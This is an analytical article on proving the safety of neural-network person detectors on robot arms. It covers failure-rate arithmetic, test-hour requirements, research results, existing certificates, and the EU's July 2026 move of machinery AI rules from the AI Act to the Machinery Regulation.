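The engineer calculates the failure rate from the parts, and neither standard requires running a machine for a million hours. Ding and colleagues list what goes into a performance level: the layout of the circuit (its category), the average time before a channel fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect, and the protection against a single cause disabling several parts.

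Suppose one channel (a sensor, a controller and a switch that cuts the power) fails dangerously once in 50 years on average. That is 2.3 failures per million hours, which is too many for level d, so the designer adds a second channel and a daily test of both. If one channel fails, the other has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of failing within the next 24 hours. Most of the remaining risk comes from single events, such as a voltage surge, that disable both channels, so the designer may use a different type of component in each.

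Software needs another approach because it does not wear out. A programming mistake is a "systematic failure", which has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the production process or something similar. This definition appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reprints the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. Engineers normally try to prevent such mistakes rather than calculate how likely they are. They follow a controlled process in which they write an exact specification, check the program against it, test it and record every change.

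### Why a neural network does not fit

The usual calculation covers faults in the detector's computer, but the network can overlook a crouching worker without any such fault. The same image would produce the same miss every time, on every arm that runs the same version, so how often the arm fails to stop depends on how often workers crouch, which no component supplier can know.

Duplicating the network does not help either, because if one copy misses a worker in an image, a second copy that receives the same image will miss the worker too. Duplication works for relays because two relays of the same type rarely fail on the same day.

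The controlled process also has a gap, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a person looks like. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, notes that machine learning is most useful for this kind of task. The training images take the place of the specification, so a reviewer has no written rule to check the network against.

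Another common explanation is that the standards assume deterministic systems, whereas learned systems are probabilistic. With a frozen network, the uncertainty is about which images it will receive and which of them it will get wrong. *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), states that even identical inputs may produce different outputs, but this is mostly wrong for such a network.

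The network's confidence score does not give the missing failure rate either. The access-control system in the thesis admits a person if the score is at least 95 per cent, but this does not mean that the system is right 95 per cent of the time, so someone has to measure its accuracy separately.

### Three million hours without a failure

If the manufacturer cannot calculate the rate of misses, it can try to measure it. Suppose that dangerous misses happen at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be so long that a detector exactly at the limit would get through it without a miss only 5 per cent of the time:

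e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3 / *λ*

For level d, *λ* is one per million hours, so the test takes about 3 million hours.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures allowed per million hours | Failure-free test | With one machine | With 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | Fewer than 10 | 0.3 million hours | 34 years | 12 days |
| c | Fewer than 3 | 1 million hours | 114 years | 42 days |
| d | Fewer than 1 | 3 million hours | 342 years | 125 days |

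A single dangerous miss during the test raises the test time required for level d to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days with a thousand machines. The allowed rate of dangerous failures also covers the whole safety function, including the controller and the switches. If they account for half of that rate, the detector needs 6 million hours without a miss.

The manufacturer can test the detector without endangering anyone by running it beside a laser scanner that stops the arm, and counting the people whom the scanner registers but the detector misses. But few manufacturers have a thousand machines to test with. The manufacturer in the earlier example, with 500 arms that each run 4,000 hours a year, would need eighteen months.

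The test hours also have to resemble later use. A 125-day test that starts in January ends in early May, so it doesn't cover summer clothing or August sun through the hall's windows. Hours when nobody approaches the arm also provide little evidence. If workers approach four times an hour, level d allows fewer than one dangerous miss in 4 million approaches.

Retraining makes the problem much worse. The new version has different parameters, so strictly speaking the test hours already collected are evidence about a different detector. If none of that evidence carries over, a manufacturer that retrains once a year never finishes its eighteen-month test. In case D, each arm gets a new version every morning, so each version collects at most 24 hours of evidence.

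### Why images are not hours

Ten million correctly classified images are not enough to show that a learned safety function is reliable. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces that many in 93 hours, and consecutive images are nearly identical. When a worker walks up for three seconds, the camera takes 90 images, but as evidence they count as much closer to one test than to 90.

Developers can instead choose varied and difficult scenes. This is a better way to find weaknesses, but they can't use the results to estimate the miss rate in a factory unless they know how often each kind of scene occurs there.

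A test on 20,000 recorded scenes, the number used in the change plan for case C, can show that a new version is much worse than the old one, but it cannot show that either version reaches level d. Even if each scene were an independent, typical approach and the detector missed nobody, the manufacturer could be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than 1 approach in about 6,700. At four approaches an hour, that still allows 600 misses per million hours, which is 600 times the limit for level d.

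### What experiments with learned detectors have found

The system that Kurzidem and colleagues built closely resembles case B. Three cameras on a laboratory ceiling monitor a robot arm, which has to stop for people but not for driverless vehicles carrying goods. The test set had 2,520 images in which people appeared 7,532 times. The detector missed 1,897 of these appearances, or about 25 per cent.

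That rate is so high partly because the researchers looked for scenes that are difficult for detectors. They sorted the dangerous situations into three groups. In the first, people were partly hidden, for example behind a box they were carrying. In the second, people were in unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe, whereas the people in common training images mostly stand or walk. In the third, people looked unusual, for instance in fire protection suits.

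The researchers aimed only for level b, which allows fewer than 10 dangerous failures per million hours, or 0.00001 per hour. They calculated that the system could reach it by combining nine consecutive images, so that it overlooks a person only if it misses them in all nine:

0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004

They add that this works only if the errors are statistically independent. In their example the errors are unlikely to be independent, because nine images at 30 images a second take about 0.3 seconds, and someone tying a shoe looks much the same in all of them. Waiting for the ninth image would also add more than half a metre to the safe distance in the earlier robot example.

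Another weakness of the calculation is that it compares a probability per decision with a limit per hour. With four approaches an hour, nine independent images would still give 16 misses per million hours, so the system would need a tenth image. This mismatch is easy to correct, unlike the assumption of independence.

The Chalmers thesis is more informative about retraining, although its system does a different job. It recognises authorised people at the entrance to a dangerous area, so its results do not show how often a detector overlooks a worker. The students trained it on 1,800 images and compared several ways of preparing them. They then changed the training procedure, mainly by training for longer, stopping when the results no longer improved, and averaging five runs:

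| Images | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | About 76% | 97.6% |
| Colour, cropped to the face | About 95–96% | 96.7% |
| Greyscale, cropped to the face | About 95–96% | 86.5% |

The same change greatly improved one version and made another much worse. Some of the difference may be chance. The earlier figures come from single runs, and the greyscale result had already improved when the students simply repeated the training. This matters for case C, because a manufacturer that retrains a detector cannot assume the result will be as good as last time.

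The students also found that versions with similar overall accuracy could differ substantially in how often they let in someone without authorisation, which is the error that matters most. Even the 97 per cent is probably too optimistic, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and the class meant to represent unauthorised people consisted of 300 images of things like background and objects. It did not adequately represent visitors, children or contractors.

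### Making the proof smaller

A manufacturer cannot realistically prove that the network meets level d by itself, but it can try to reduce how much it has to prove. One way is to define an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the detector has to work. Kurzidem and colleagues specify factors such as lighting, the layout of the hall and how people move. For example, they assume that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second and move their arms and legs at up to 2 metres per second.

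A narrow domain needs fewer tests, but the arm or the factory then has to enforce the domain's limits on things like lighting and clothing. The researchers expect to extend the domain whenever they discover a factor they overlooked, so a manufacturer should not treat its first version of the domain as complete.

Developers can then connect the domain, the training data, the test results and the remaining weaknesses in a safety case. Kurzidem and colleagues adapt a process from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in which developers repeat the cycle of requirements, data collection, design and testing until they have enough evidence. A safety case makes it much easier for an assessor to find gaps, but it does not establish how much evidence is enough for level d, so two careful assessors could read the same argument and disagree.

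#### Adding a second sensor

Adding a second sensor of a different kind can reduce the amount of proof needed far more. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes orchard robots that look for people with both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A safety controller rated at level e compares the results. If one channel detects a person within 4 metres but the system finds no high-visibility vest, the robot can stop, because the person may be breaking the clothing rule.

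Relying on the other sensor as well could greatly reduce the testing needed. If the network misses 1 approach in 4,000, the other sensor misses 1 in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same approach 1 time in 4 million, which is about the limit for level d at four approaches an hour. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses no more than 1 in 4,000, the manufacturer needs about 12,000 approaches without a miss, which a single arm can collect in nine months.

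But the result depends almost entirely on the network and its fallback failing independently. Kurzidem and colleagues use conventional motion detection as a fallback for people in unusual poses. It should work well for someone who bends down, but not for someone who kneels motionless behind a trolley, and the network may miss that person too. If 1 per cent of the network's misses are of this kind, the pair overlooks 1 approach in 400,000, which is ten times too many. Measuring such rare shared misses directly takes about as many approaches as testing for level d without a second sensor.

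A laser scanner is better to pair with the learned function because it does not have to recognise people or wait for them to move. But if the scanner already reaches level d by itself, the manufacturer has returned to the fixed limits of case A.

#### Recognising unfamiliar images

A monitor can also check whether an image is unlike those in the training data and slow the arm if it is. Very dark or blurred images are easy to flag. An image of a worker in a protective suit is harder, because most of it still shows a familiar, well-lit hall. The monitor therefore has its own miss rate, which the manufacturer has to measure, and every false alarm slows production.

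#### Reusing evidence after retraining

For case C, replaying recorded approaches may be the most promising option. The manufacturer could store 12 million five-second recordings, along with a scanner's record of when somebody was there. At 30 images a second and 50 kilobytes per image, the recordings would take up about 90 terabytes. A data centre could run a retrained detector on all of them in days, so the manufacturer would not have to wait eighteen months for evidence on the new version.

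The test recordings become less useful if the manufacturer changes the camera, and they don't show work clothes introduced later. The developers must also keep them out of training, even though they would most like to train on the recordings in which the safety function missed a person. If they do train on one of these, they have to find comparable new recordings for the test.

Replay is much less practical for case D. At 1,000 images a second, the arm's own computer would need about three weeks to process the whole collection, but the detector changes every night.

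### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its planned successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the main international document on AI in safety functions. It is a technical report, so it informs developers but does not impose requirements. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

The report suggests sorting AI by two questions. The first is how the AI relates to the safety function. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety system in use, and at level B it only helps to develop that system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the designers have separated the two well enough that the AI cannot affect the safety function.

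The second question is whether known methods can show that the technology is safe. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, and additional methods can fill the gaps they leave for class II. No known set of methods reduces the risk of class III technology far enough. According to the report, deep-learning models will probably fall mostly into class II or III, although the ordinary software that runs them can be class I.

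Applied to the robot arms, the scheme gives roughly this result:

| Learned part | Usage level | May it learn while in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping program behind a fixed limiter (case A) | D | Yes |
| Camera that slows the arm early, so that a scanner has to stop it less often | C | No |
| Frozen detector that triggers the stop (case B) | A | No |
| Detector that the manufacturer retrains (case C) | A | No, but the manufacturer can retrain it during development |
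| Detector that adjusts itself on site (case D) | A | No, so the scheme excludes it |

This is the clearest technical statement against case D. According to the report, the problem is that a function which keeps improving moves gradually away from the behaviour its developers tested.

The report is less helpful for case B. The detector is acceptable if it falls in class II but not in class III, and its class depends on whether additional methods can fill the gap. The testing company Nemko Digital points out that the report does not link AI to specific safety integrity levels. A manufacturer can use the report to organise the evidence for a detector, but not to determine how many misses are acceptable.

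ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part technical specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which should go further. Part 1 will contain requirements, and the project has been on the work programme since May 2024. Part 2 will give guidance on methods and system designs, including conventional safety functions around AI, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

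Kurzidem and colleagues call TS 22440 the most promising of the coming standards but note that developers cannot apply it yet. (Their institute helps to write it.)

### Products that already have a certificate

At least one learned person detector has a safety certificate. In April 2025, the Czech company Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its camera sensor NeuraSafe had reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Technický týdeník, a Czech engineering weekly, reports that TÜV issued the certificate and that it was the first in the world for an AI-based safety sensor. When a person enters a dangerous zone, the sensor stops the machine, prevents it from starting or warns the operator. According to Brno Region, Invanta's sensors contain a camera, a computer with a neural network and a module that communicates with the machine.

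The certificate is significant because it shows that an assessor was willing to approve such a product. But SIL 1 allows up to 10 dangerous failures per million hours, and the default for a robot's protective stop corresponds to the stricter SIL 2. Invanta's announcement includes no miss rate and no explanation of how the assessor accounted for people the network fails to detect. It also mentions no type examination under machinery law, so a robot maker should not assume that the certificate replaces one.

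Field experience could in principle support a claim at this level. Technický týdeník reports that Invanta had sold more than 70 units of an earlier sensor, NeuraSmart. Seventy sensors running day and night would accumulate the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1 in about six months. Those hours would be evidence for NeuraSafe only if it used the same network in similar conditions and the misses had been recorded.

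For comparison, the testing company exida certified an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair to SIL 2 and level d in June 2026. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) defines the sensor's task as detecting "persons, body parts or hazardous objects larger than the device's detection capability". The sensor does not have to distinguish people from other objects, so a laboratory can test it with objects of known size. Its probability of a dangerous failure is below 0.15 per million hours, according to All About Industries. The certificate does not indicate that the safety function is learned.

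Other announcements are easy to misread. The German company LUIS advertises the "world's first safe AI camera", but so far the camera only warns drivers, and automatic braking is still an aim. TÜV Rheinland has certified the safe development of AI-based vehicle systems under ISO/PAS 8800. This certification covers a company's development process, and a good process can still produce a detector that misses too many people.

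### Whether notified bodies can judge the evidence

Some notified bodies already offer this service. The Danish Technological Institute's certification body is designated for type examination and unit verification under the Machinery Regulation. The institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* describes it as one of the few organisations in Europe approved to examine self-evolving safety functions, and gives the example of a camera that detects people around robots. The institute's working definition of "self-evolving" includes models that finished training before use, so the institute would expect the manufacturer in case B to get a certificate.

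A designation shows that a national authority considers the body competent, but it does not show that the body has a sound method for neural networks. The institute also offers to advise manufacturers while they develop their AI. A notified body may not advise on machines it assesses, so the institute would have to keep the two services strictly apart, which may be difficult in a field with so few specialists.

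According to the European Commission's minutes, in April 2025 the coordination group of notified bodies had not yet decided whether to set up a new specialist group for AI safety functions or give the work to an existing one.

Practical test instructions are beginning to appear, but for less demanding products. *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from the German testing and certification body DGUV Test, covers cameras that warn the drivers of construction machines and similar vehicles. A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions, and stands partly hidden in at least 10 more, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. The system must detect the person every time. During the test, the machine is stationary and there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke.

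These tests are sensible for a warning device, because they include kneeling and partly hidden people, whom detectors often miss. They would not be enough for a protective stop, because a detector that passes all of 150 such trials could still have a true miss rate of about 2 per cent. The test person must also be between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall, which leaves out some adult workers.

Under DGUV Test's rule for modified products, an assessor tests only the differences from the original product after a change to individual assemblies. This works for a new bracket or cable, but retraining can change a network's response to any image, so the assessor cannot tell in advance which tests to leave out. A certificate that TÜV Italia issued for a conventional radar sensor has a more cautious rule. The manufacturer must report even minor modifications to the notified body, but the body still has to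 decide how much testing to repeat.

Notified bodies could make that decision easier by jointly keeping a large set of test scenes that no manufacturer has seen. They could run every retrained detector on it and add scenes whenever a detector in use misses somebody. Passing would not prove that a detector meets level d either, but the hidden scenes would stop developers from tuning a detector to a known test. Without a common minimum requirement, one body might insist on a second sensor while another accepts a test on 20,000 images, and the manufacturer can choose between them.

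## Should machinery law or the AI Act set the rules for AI in machines?

Notified bodies would have less room to disagree if a law specified what a manufacturer must show about a learned safety function. Until July 2026, the AI Act was going to set some of these requirements. The EU has since moved this task to machinery law, where most of the necessary rules do not exist yet.

Annex I to the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act applies alongside the product's own law. Machinery was the first entry in Section A, so the manufacturer of a robot arm with high-risk AI would have had to meet both the safety requirements of machinery law and the AI Act's requirements on, for example, training data and human oversight. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly.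 The EU instead has to bring the Act's requirements into each product law.

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The stated reason is that machinery law and the AI Act might overlap if both applied to the same machine.

The Commission does not seem to have proposed this move. The full title of its proposal, as given in *AI Omnibus deal* by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, names the AI Act and the aviation regulation but not the Machinery Regulation. So Parliament and the Council probably added it during their negotiations. EDRi also complains that the reform had no proper impact assessment.

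### What still applies directly

Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few parts of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Article 6(1) determines which systems are high-risk, Article 60a allows tests in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. The rules on regulatory sandboxes (test programmes supervised by an authority) apply only once machinery law contains the AI requirements. The AI Act's fines are not among the parts that apply, so each member state sets the penalties under machinery law.

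Article 60a could help the manufacturer in case D, whose detector adjusts itself on site. It lets member states allow unapproved systems to be tested outside the laboratory to check whether the systems meet the AI Act's requirements. The member state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the manufacturer must then agree a test plan with the national authority.

Most of the conditions come from Article 60, which covers similar tests of other high-risk systems. Participants must give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and it may last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Article 60 also requires that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, but Article 60a omits this condition. The condition would make little sense for a robot arm, since nobody can reverse a collision, but without it a separate safeguard such as a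 laser scanner is more important.

A year of testing would show how the detector changes in a real factory, but it would not show that the detector is reliable enough. Ten arms that each run 4,000 hours a year give 40,000 hours of evidence, and showing that the detector meets performance level d takes about 3 million hours without a miss.

### The requirements the Commission has to add

A new paragraph in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III by delegated act, so the EU has not simply exempted machines from the AI Act's requirements. The new requirements must reflect Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15) as well as Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, and must apply by 2 August 2028. They must provide a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act.

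This duty is stronger than the one for aviation, which was already in Section B. For aviation, the Commission only has to take the requirements of Section 2 into account when it adopts certain rules, and it has no deadline.

Some of the requirements would fill gaps in machinery law, while others overlap with what it already contains:

| AI Act | What it requires | Closest rule in machinery law today |
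|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Risk assessment before sale, including intended evolution |
| Article 10 | Relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing | A general description of the data in some technical files |
| Article 11 | Detailed technical documentation | A technical file that need not list trained parameters |
| Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs, which the provider keeps for at least six months | One year of data on safety-related decisions, for self-evolving machines |
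| Article 13 | Instructions that state the system's accuracy and limitations | General instructions for use |
| Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system and intervene | Stop controls and the possibility of correction |
| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Limits on errors, on hazardous changes and on corruption of software |
| Article 17 | A quality management system | Only under module H |
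| Articles 72 and 73 | Monitoring in use and reports of serious incidents | Sample tests and a complaints register, where appropriate |

Machinery law already sets the longer minimum period for keeping logs. The AI Act gives logs a broader purpose, however, because they must also support monitoring by the provider. If the Commission carries this purpose over into machinery law, it will be clear that a manufacturer may use its own safety data to look for faults. The word "exclusively" in section 1.2.1 now leaves this in doubt.

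### Feedback loops in a detector that keeps learning

Article 15 contains the AI Act's most specific design rule for case D. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers of systems that continue to learn after sale must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs may influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain.

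A self-adjusting detector can easily create such a loop. Suppose it trains each night on the day's images and uses its own outputs as the correct answers. If it misses a visitor in a dark coat, it stores that image as an example of an empty floor. The next version is then slightly more likely to miss people in dark coats, and will store more wrong examples. Suppose people in dark coats approach the arm 100 times a day and the detector misses 10 of them at first. If misses grow by a fifth each night, after ten nights it will miss about 62 of the 100 approaches a day.

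The manufacturer can break the loop by taking the correct answers from another source, such as a laser scanner that detects the visitor whatever they are wearing. It could also have the detector learn only from images that a person has checked, although this loses much of the convenience of automatic learning.

Machinery law has no rule on feedback loops, but its general ban on changes that could lead to hazardous situations applies when a loop causes such a change. The ban is stricter than Article 15 of the AI Act, because a manufacturer could satisfy Article 15 by reducing a loop "as far as possible" and still have a detector that gets worse. The Commission's new power lets it add requirements to Annex III, so it should not be able to replace the ban with the softer rule. If it added the Article 15 rule, manufacturers and notified bodies would have a particular fault to look for, and the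 ban would still determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Company duties in a list of design requirements

Some of the rules that the Commission must transfer do not fit well in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The annex mainly describes how a machine must be designed and built, whereas Articles 17, 72 and 73 of the AI Act describe what a company must do, including after the sale. The Machinery Regulation puts the manufacturer's continuing duties in Article 10, which the Commission cannot amend by delegated act.

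The Commission could require a machine to be able to collect data on its own performance and send them to the manufacturer. This would fit the style of Annex III, but it would not oblige the manufacturer to read the data. To reflect Article 72 properly, the annex would need to require the manufacturer to analyse the data for as long as the machine is in use. The new Article 8 gives the Commission good grounds to write such a duty because it explicitly lists Article 72. However, a manufacturer might argue in court that a continuing duty on companies is not a "health and safety requirement".

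### What the list leaves out

The Commission's list does not include Article 43(4) of the AI Act, under which changes that the provider determined in advance do not count as substantial. For case D, this rule is the Act's main legal basis for learning after sale.

The documentation rules may bring back part of it. Article 11 refers to Annex IV of the AI Act, which requires a detailed description of any predetermined changes and of the technical means that keep the system compliant. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include these changes too. Both articles are in Section 2, so the Commission has to reflect them. The manufacturer in case D would then have to document how the detector may change and what keeps it within those bounds, which the Machinery Regulation does not clearly require today.

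Requiring manufacturers to describe planned changes in the technical file would not restore the legal effect of Article 43(4) of the AI Act. Under machinery law, a planned change falls outside the definition of a substantial modification, whether or not the plan is in the technical file. A manufacturer that leaves the plan out would break the new documentation rule but could still argue that it had planned the change. To close this gap, the EU would have to amend Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation, because the delegated acts can change only Annex III.

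Two other omissions affect people who work with the machine or take it over:

- Article 26 puts duties on companies that use high-risk AI. Besides reporting risks, an employer must monitor the system and inform workers and their representatives before using it at work. Design requirements for manufacturers cannot easily replace these duties. General workplace safety law still applies, but it was not written for learning machines.
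- Article 25 helps a company that becomes responsible for an AI system by substantially modifying it. Since July 2026, it has required the original provider to share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give technical access for testing. A factory that retrains a robot's detector and legally becomes the manufacturer would need exactly this help, but the rule does not apply to machines and is not on the list.

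### The eighteen months before August 2028

The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, eighteen months before the deadline for the new AI requirements. During those months, manufacturers must meet all the existing rules, including the limits on self-evolving machines, the record-keeping duties and compulsory third-party assessment for the systems in Part A of Annex I. They do not have to meet the AI Act's rules on training data, feedback loops, monitoring or incident reports.

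Ståhl and Romani call this a "two-year limbo" and blame the removal of machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable rules. The gap is real, but the move to Section B did not cause it. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for all products in Annex I from August 2027 to August 2028, so they would not have applied to robot arms any sooner if machinery had stayed in Section A.

Their claim that machinery law has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is also too strong, because section 1.2.1 sets limits on learning. The claim is accurate for data governance and for monitoring after sale.

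The move did change the risk after August 2028. The AI Act would have applied automatically on that date under Section A, but under Section B nothing applies until the Commission adopts the delegated acts, and the EU provided no fallback if they are late. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this to four. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to notify them of the acts by early April 2028, which could leave manufacturers only four months with the adopted text.

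Ståhl and Romani wrote in August 2026 that the Commission had launched the work. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December.

#### Borrowing standards from the AI Act

In the meantime, Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation extends the presumption of conformity to systems that follow AI Act standards, but only for the requirements in Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems".

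It is currently unclear what the presumption covers. Annex III has no requirements specifically for high-risk AI systems until the delegated acts add them, and the classification rule in Article 6(1) does not apply until 2 August 2028. A manufacturer could argue that the presumption already covers the existing rules on self-evolving machines, but a standard written for AI in general is unlikely to show that a robot arm stays within its defined task and movement space.

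There are also few finished AI Act standards to borrow from. In July 2026, the European standards organisations published EN 18286, the first standard to support the Act. It covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI and is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, Digital Policy Alert reports. All the other standards the Commission had requested on high-risk AI were still in development later in October, after missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

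A quality management standard can help a company decide who approves a retrained detector, but it does not set a limit on how many people the detector may miss. It also contains organisational requirements, and the Commission's request does not let machinery committees make such requirements a condition of conformity. If the delegated acts include a version of Article 17, the Commission will probably have to change that request.

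Trade unions have another reason to be wary of relying on standards. Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee. The process of developing the standards is also contested. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

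### Two meanings of "safety component"

The delegated acts will apply only to AI systems that are high-risk under the AI Act. For most machines, that depends on whether the system is a "safety component", which the two laws define differently.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a component counts as a safety component only if it serves a safety function, is sold separately, and would endanger people if it failed. The machine must also be able to work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place.

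Under the AI Act, a component counts as a safety component if either it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property or its failure endangers them. This applies whether or not the component is sold separately.

| Learned component | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Self-adjusting detector sold separately (case D) | Yes | Yes |
| The same detector, built in by the arm's manufacturer | No, although Part A of Annex I covers it under another entry | Yes |
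| Grasping program that could throw a part at someone (case A) | No | Yes, because its failure endangers people |
| Camera that slows the arm early, while a scanner protects people | No | Probably not, if the scanner works without it |

The July 2026 amendments were meant to narrow the AI Act's definition. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, user assistance and similar functions. But Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. If a bad grasp could injure someone, the grasping program still meets the definition, even if its maker calls it "optimisation".

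The unions' example of a forklift with automatic emergency braking also clearly meets the current definition, since the brake's purpose is to prevent collisions. Ståhl and Romani worry mainly about further narrowing. If the EU deleted the second condition, whether a system met the definition would depend entirely on how the provider described its intended purpose. A forklift maker might then describe the brake as driver assistance and argue that the driver remains responsible for stopping.

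EDRi is concerned that AI in machines can affect the pace of work, the allocation of tasks and the monitoring of workers, and that these effects may be harder to capture if companies present the systems as efficiency tools. The AI Act still covers part of this directly, because its separate list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks based on their behaviour. The rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027.

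A combined system could escape most of the AI Act, however. Suppose the detector in case D also measures how fast each worker changes the bin and reports it to the supervisor. Article 2(2) exempts systems that are high-risk as part of a machine from most of the Act, with no exception for those that are also on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Read literally, it would exempt worker monitoring that is added to a safety detector. A court might avoid this result by treating the two functions as separate systems, but the EU should have ruled it out in the law, as it did for products in Section A.

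### The case for machinery law

Ståhl and Romani report that the machinery industry lobbied for the change as a way to simplify compliance and make European companies more competitive. Supporters can point to duplicated work, cost and the machinery sector's expertise.

According to EUROGIP, the aim is to spare manufacturers from needing separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component under the AI Act and for the complete machine under machinery law.

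The saving is probably smaller than this suggests. For Section A products, the AI Act already requires the provider to follow the product law's assessment procedure and check the AI requirements as part of it. It also allows a single set of technical documentation and lets companies cover AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. The recitals of the July 2026 regulation mention several of these mechanisms but do not estimate how much moving machinery to Section B will save.

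Some duplication would have remained, because notified bodies for Section A products must apply for a separate designation under the AI Act by January 2028. Notified bodies for machinery no longer have to, which saves them work but also removes an outside check on whether they understand AI.

Manufacturers would also have had to apply both laws' definitions of a substantial modification. Now only machinery law's definition applies. Using one definition is simpler, but this one is the weaker of the two.

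The argument from expertise is more convincing. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but nobody can say what is appropriate for a person detector without knowing the robot arm's speed, its brakes and whether a scanner backs up the camera. Machinery engineers use numerical targets to answer such questions.

Article 14, which requires human oversight, has the same problem. Oversight is a sensible safeguard for software that ranks job applicants, because someone can review the ranking before acting on it, but there is no time to review a protective stop that has to begin within a tenth of a second. In case D, useful oversight would mean that a person approves each new version of the detector, or can at least reject it, and a rule written for machines could specify this.

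### The case for the AI Act

The unions and EDRi can accept that machines need detailed rules of their own and still object to removing the general ones first. EDRi argues that the EU designed the AI Act to apply across sectors because product safety law deals with physical danger and was not designed for the full range of risks AI poses to fundamental rights. The wording of the new Article 8 supports this concern, since it empowers the Commission to add "health and safety requirements". Rules against biased data would count as such requirements if the bias makes a detector miss people with darker skin, but probably not if it makes a machine's software treat some workers unfairly without endangering them.

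Ståhl and Romani argue that the separation is unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The July 2026 regulation added another way for products that stay in Section A. By August 2027, the Commission must identify where a product law already provides equal or better protection, and can then stop the matching AI Act requirements from applying.

Parliament and the Council could have used this method for machinery too, keeping each general rule in place until someone showed it was redundant. Instead, they removed the AI Act's rules for machinery, and the Commission has to restore each one. If it overlooks one or writes it badly, workers lose protection. EUROGIP, which takes neither side, notes that the aim is to reorganise the obligations but that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

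### What each law would do about case D

The two laws differ on how to handle a detector that keeps learning. The AI Act accepts that some systems will keep learning and relies heavily on supervision after sale. One of its recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with such systems' risks in time. The Machinery Regulation instead tries to prevent any hazardous changes.

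| Rule for case D | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | Both laws, as originally planned | Machinery Regulation after the delegated acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body before sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on hazardous changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specific rule on feedback loops | No | Yes | Yes, if the Commission transfers it fully |
| Continuous monitoring by the manufacturer | No | Yes | Yes, if Annex III can contain such a duty |
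| Employer must report risks to the manufacturer | No | Yes | No |

Workers near the arm are safest with both the ban and the monitoring. The unions have not asked for the AI Act to replace machinery law, and they should not want it to, because the AI Act alone would give the detector more freedom to change. The original design would have combined the two laws from August 2028. The sectoral approach can nearly match this and could fit robot arms better, but only if the Commission transfers the monitoring duty in full and the EU deals separately with employers.

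Machinery law may be stricter in one respect. Under the AI Act's transition rule, a manufacturer that sells one unit of a system before the high-risk rules apply can go on selling the same model without meeting them if the design does not change significantly. The Machinery Regulation normally applies to each machine when the manufacturer first supplies it. Unless the delegated acts include a similar exemption, every new unit sold after they take effect will have to meet them, even if the model is old.

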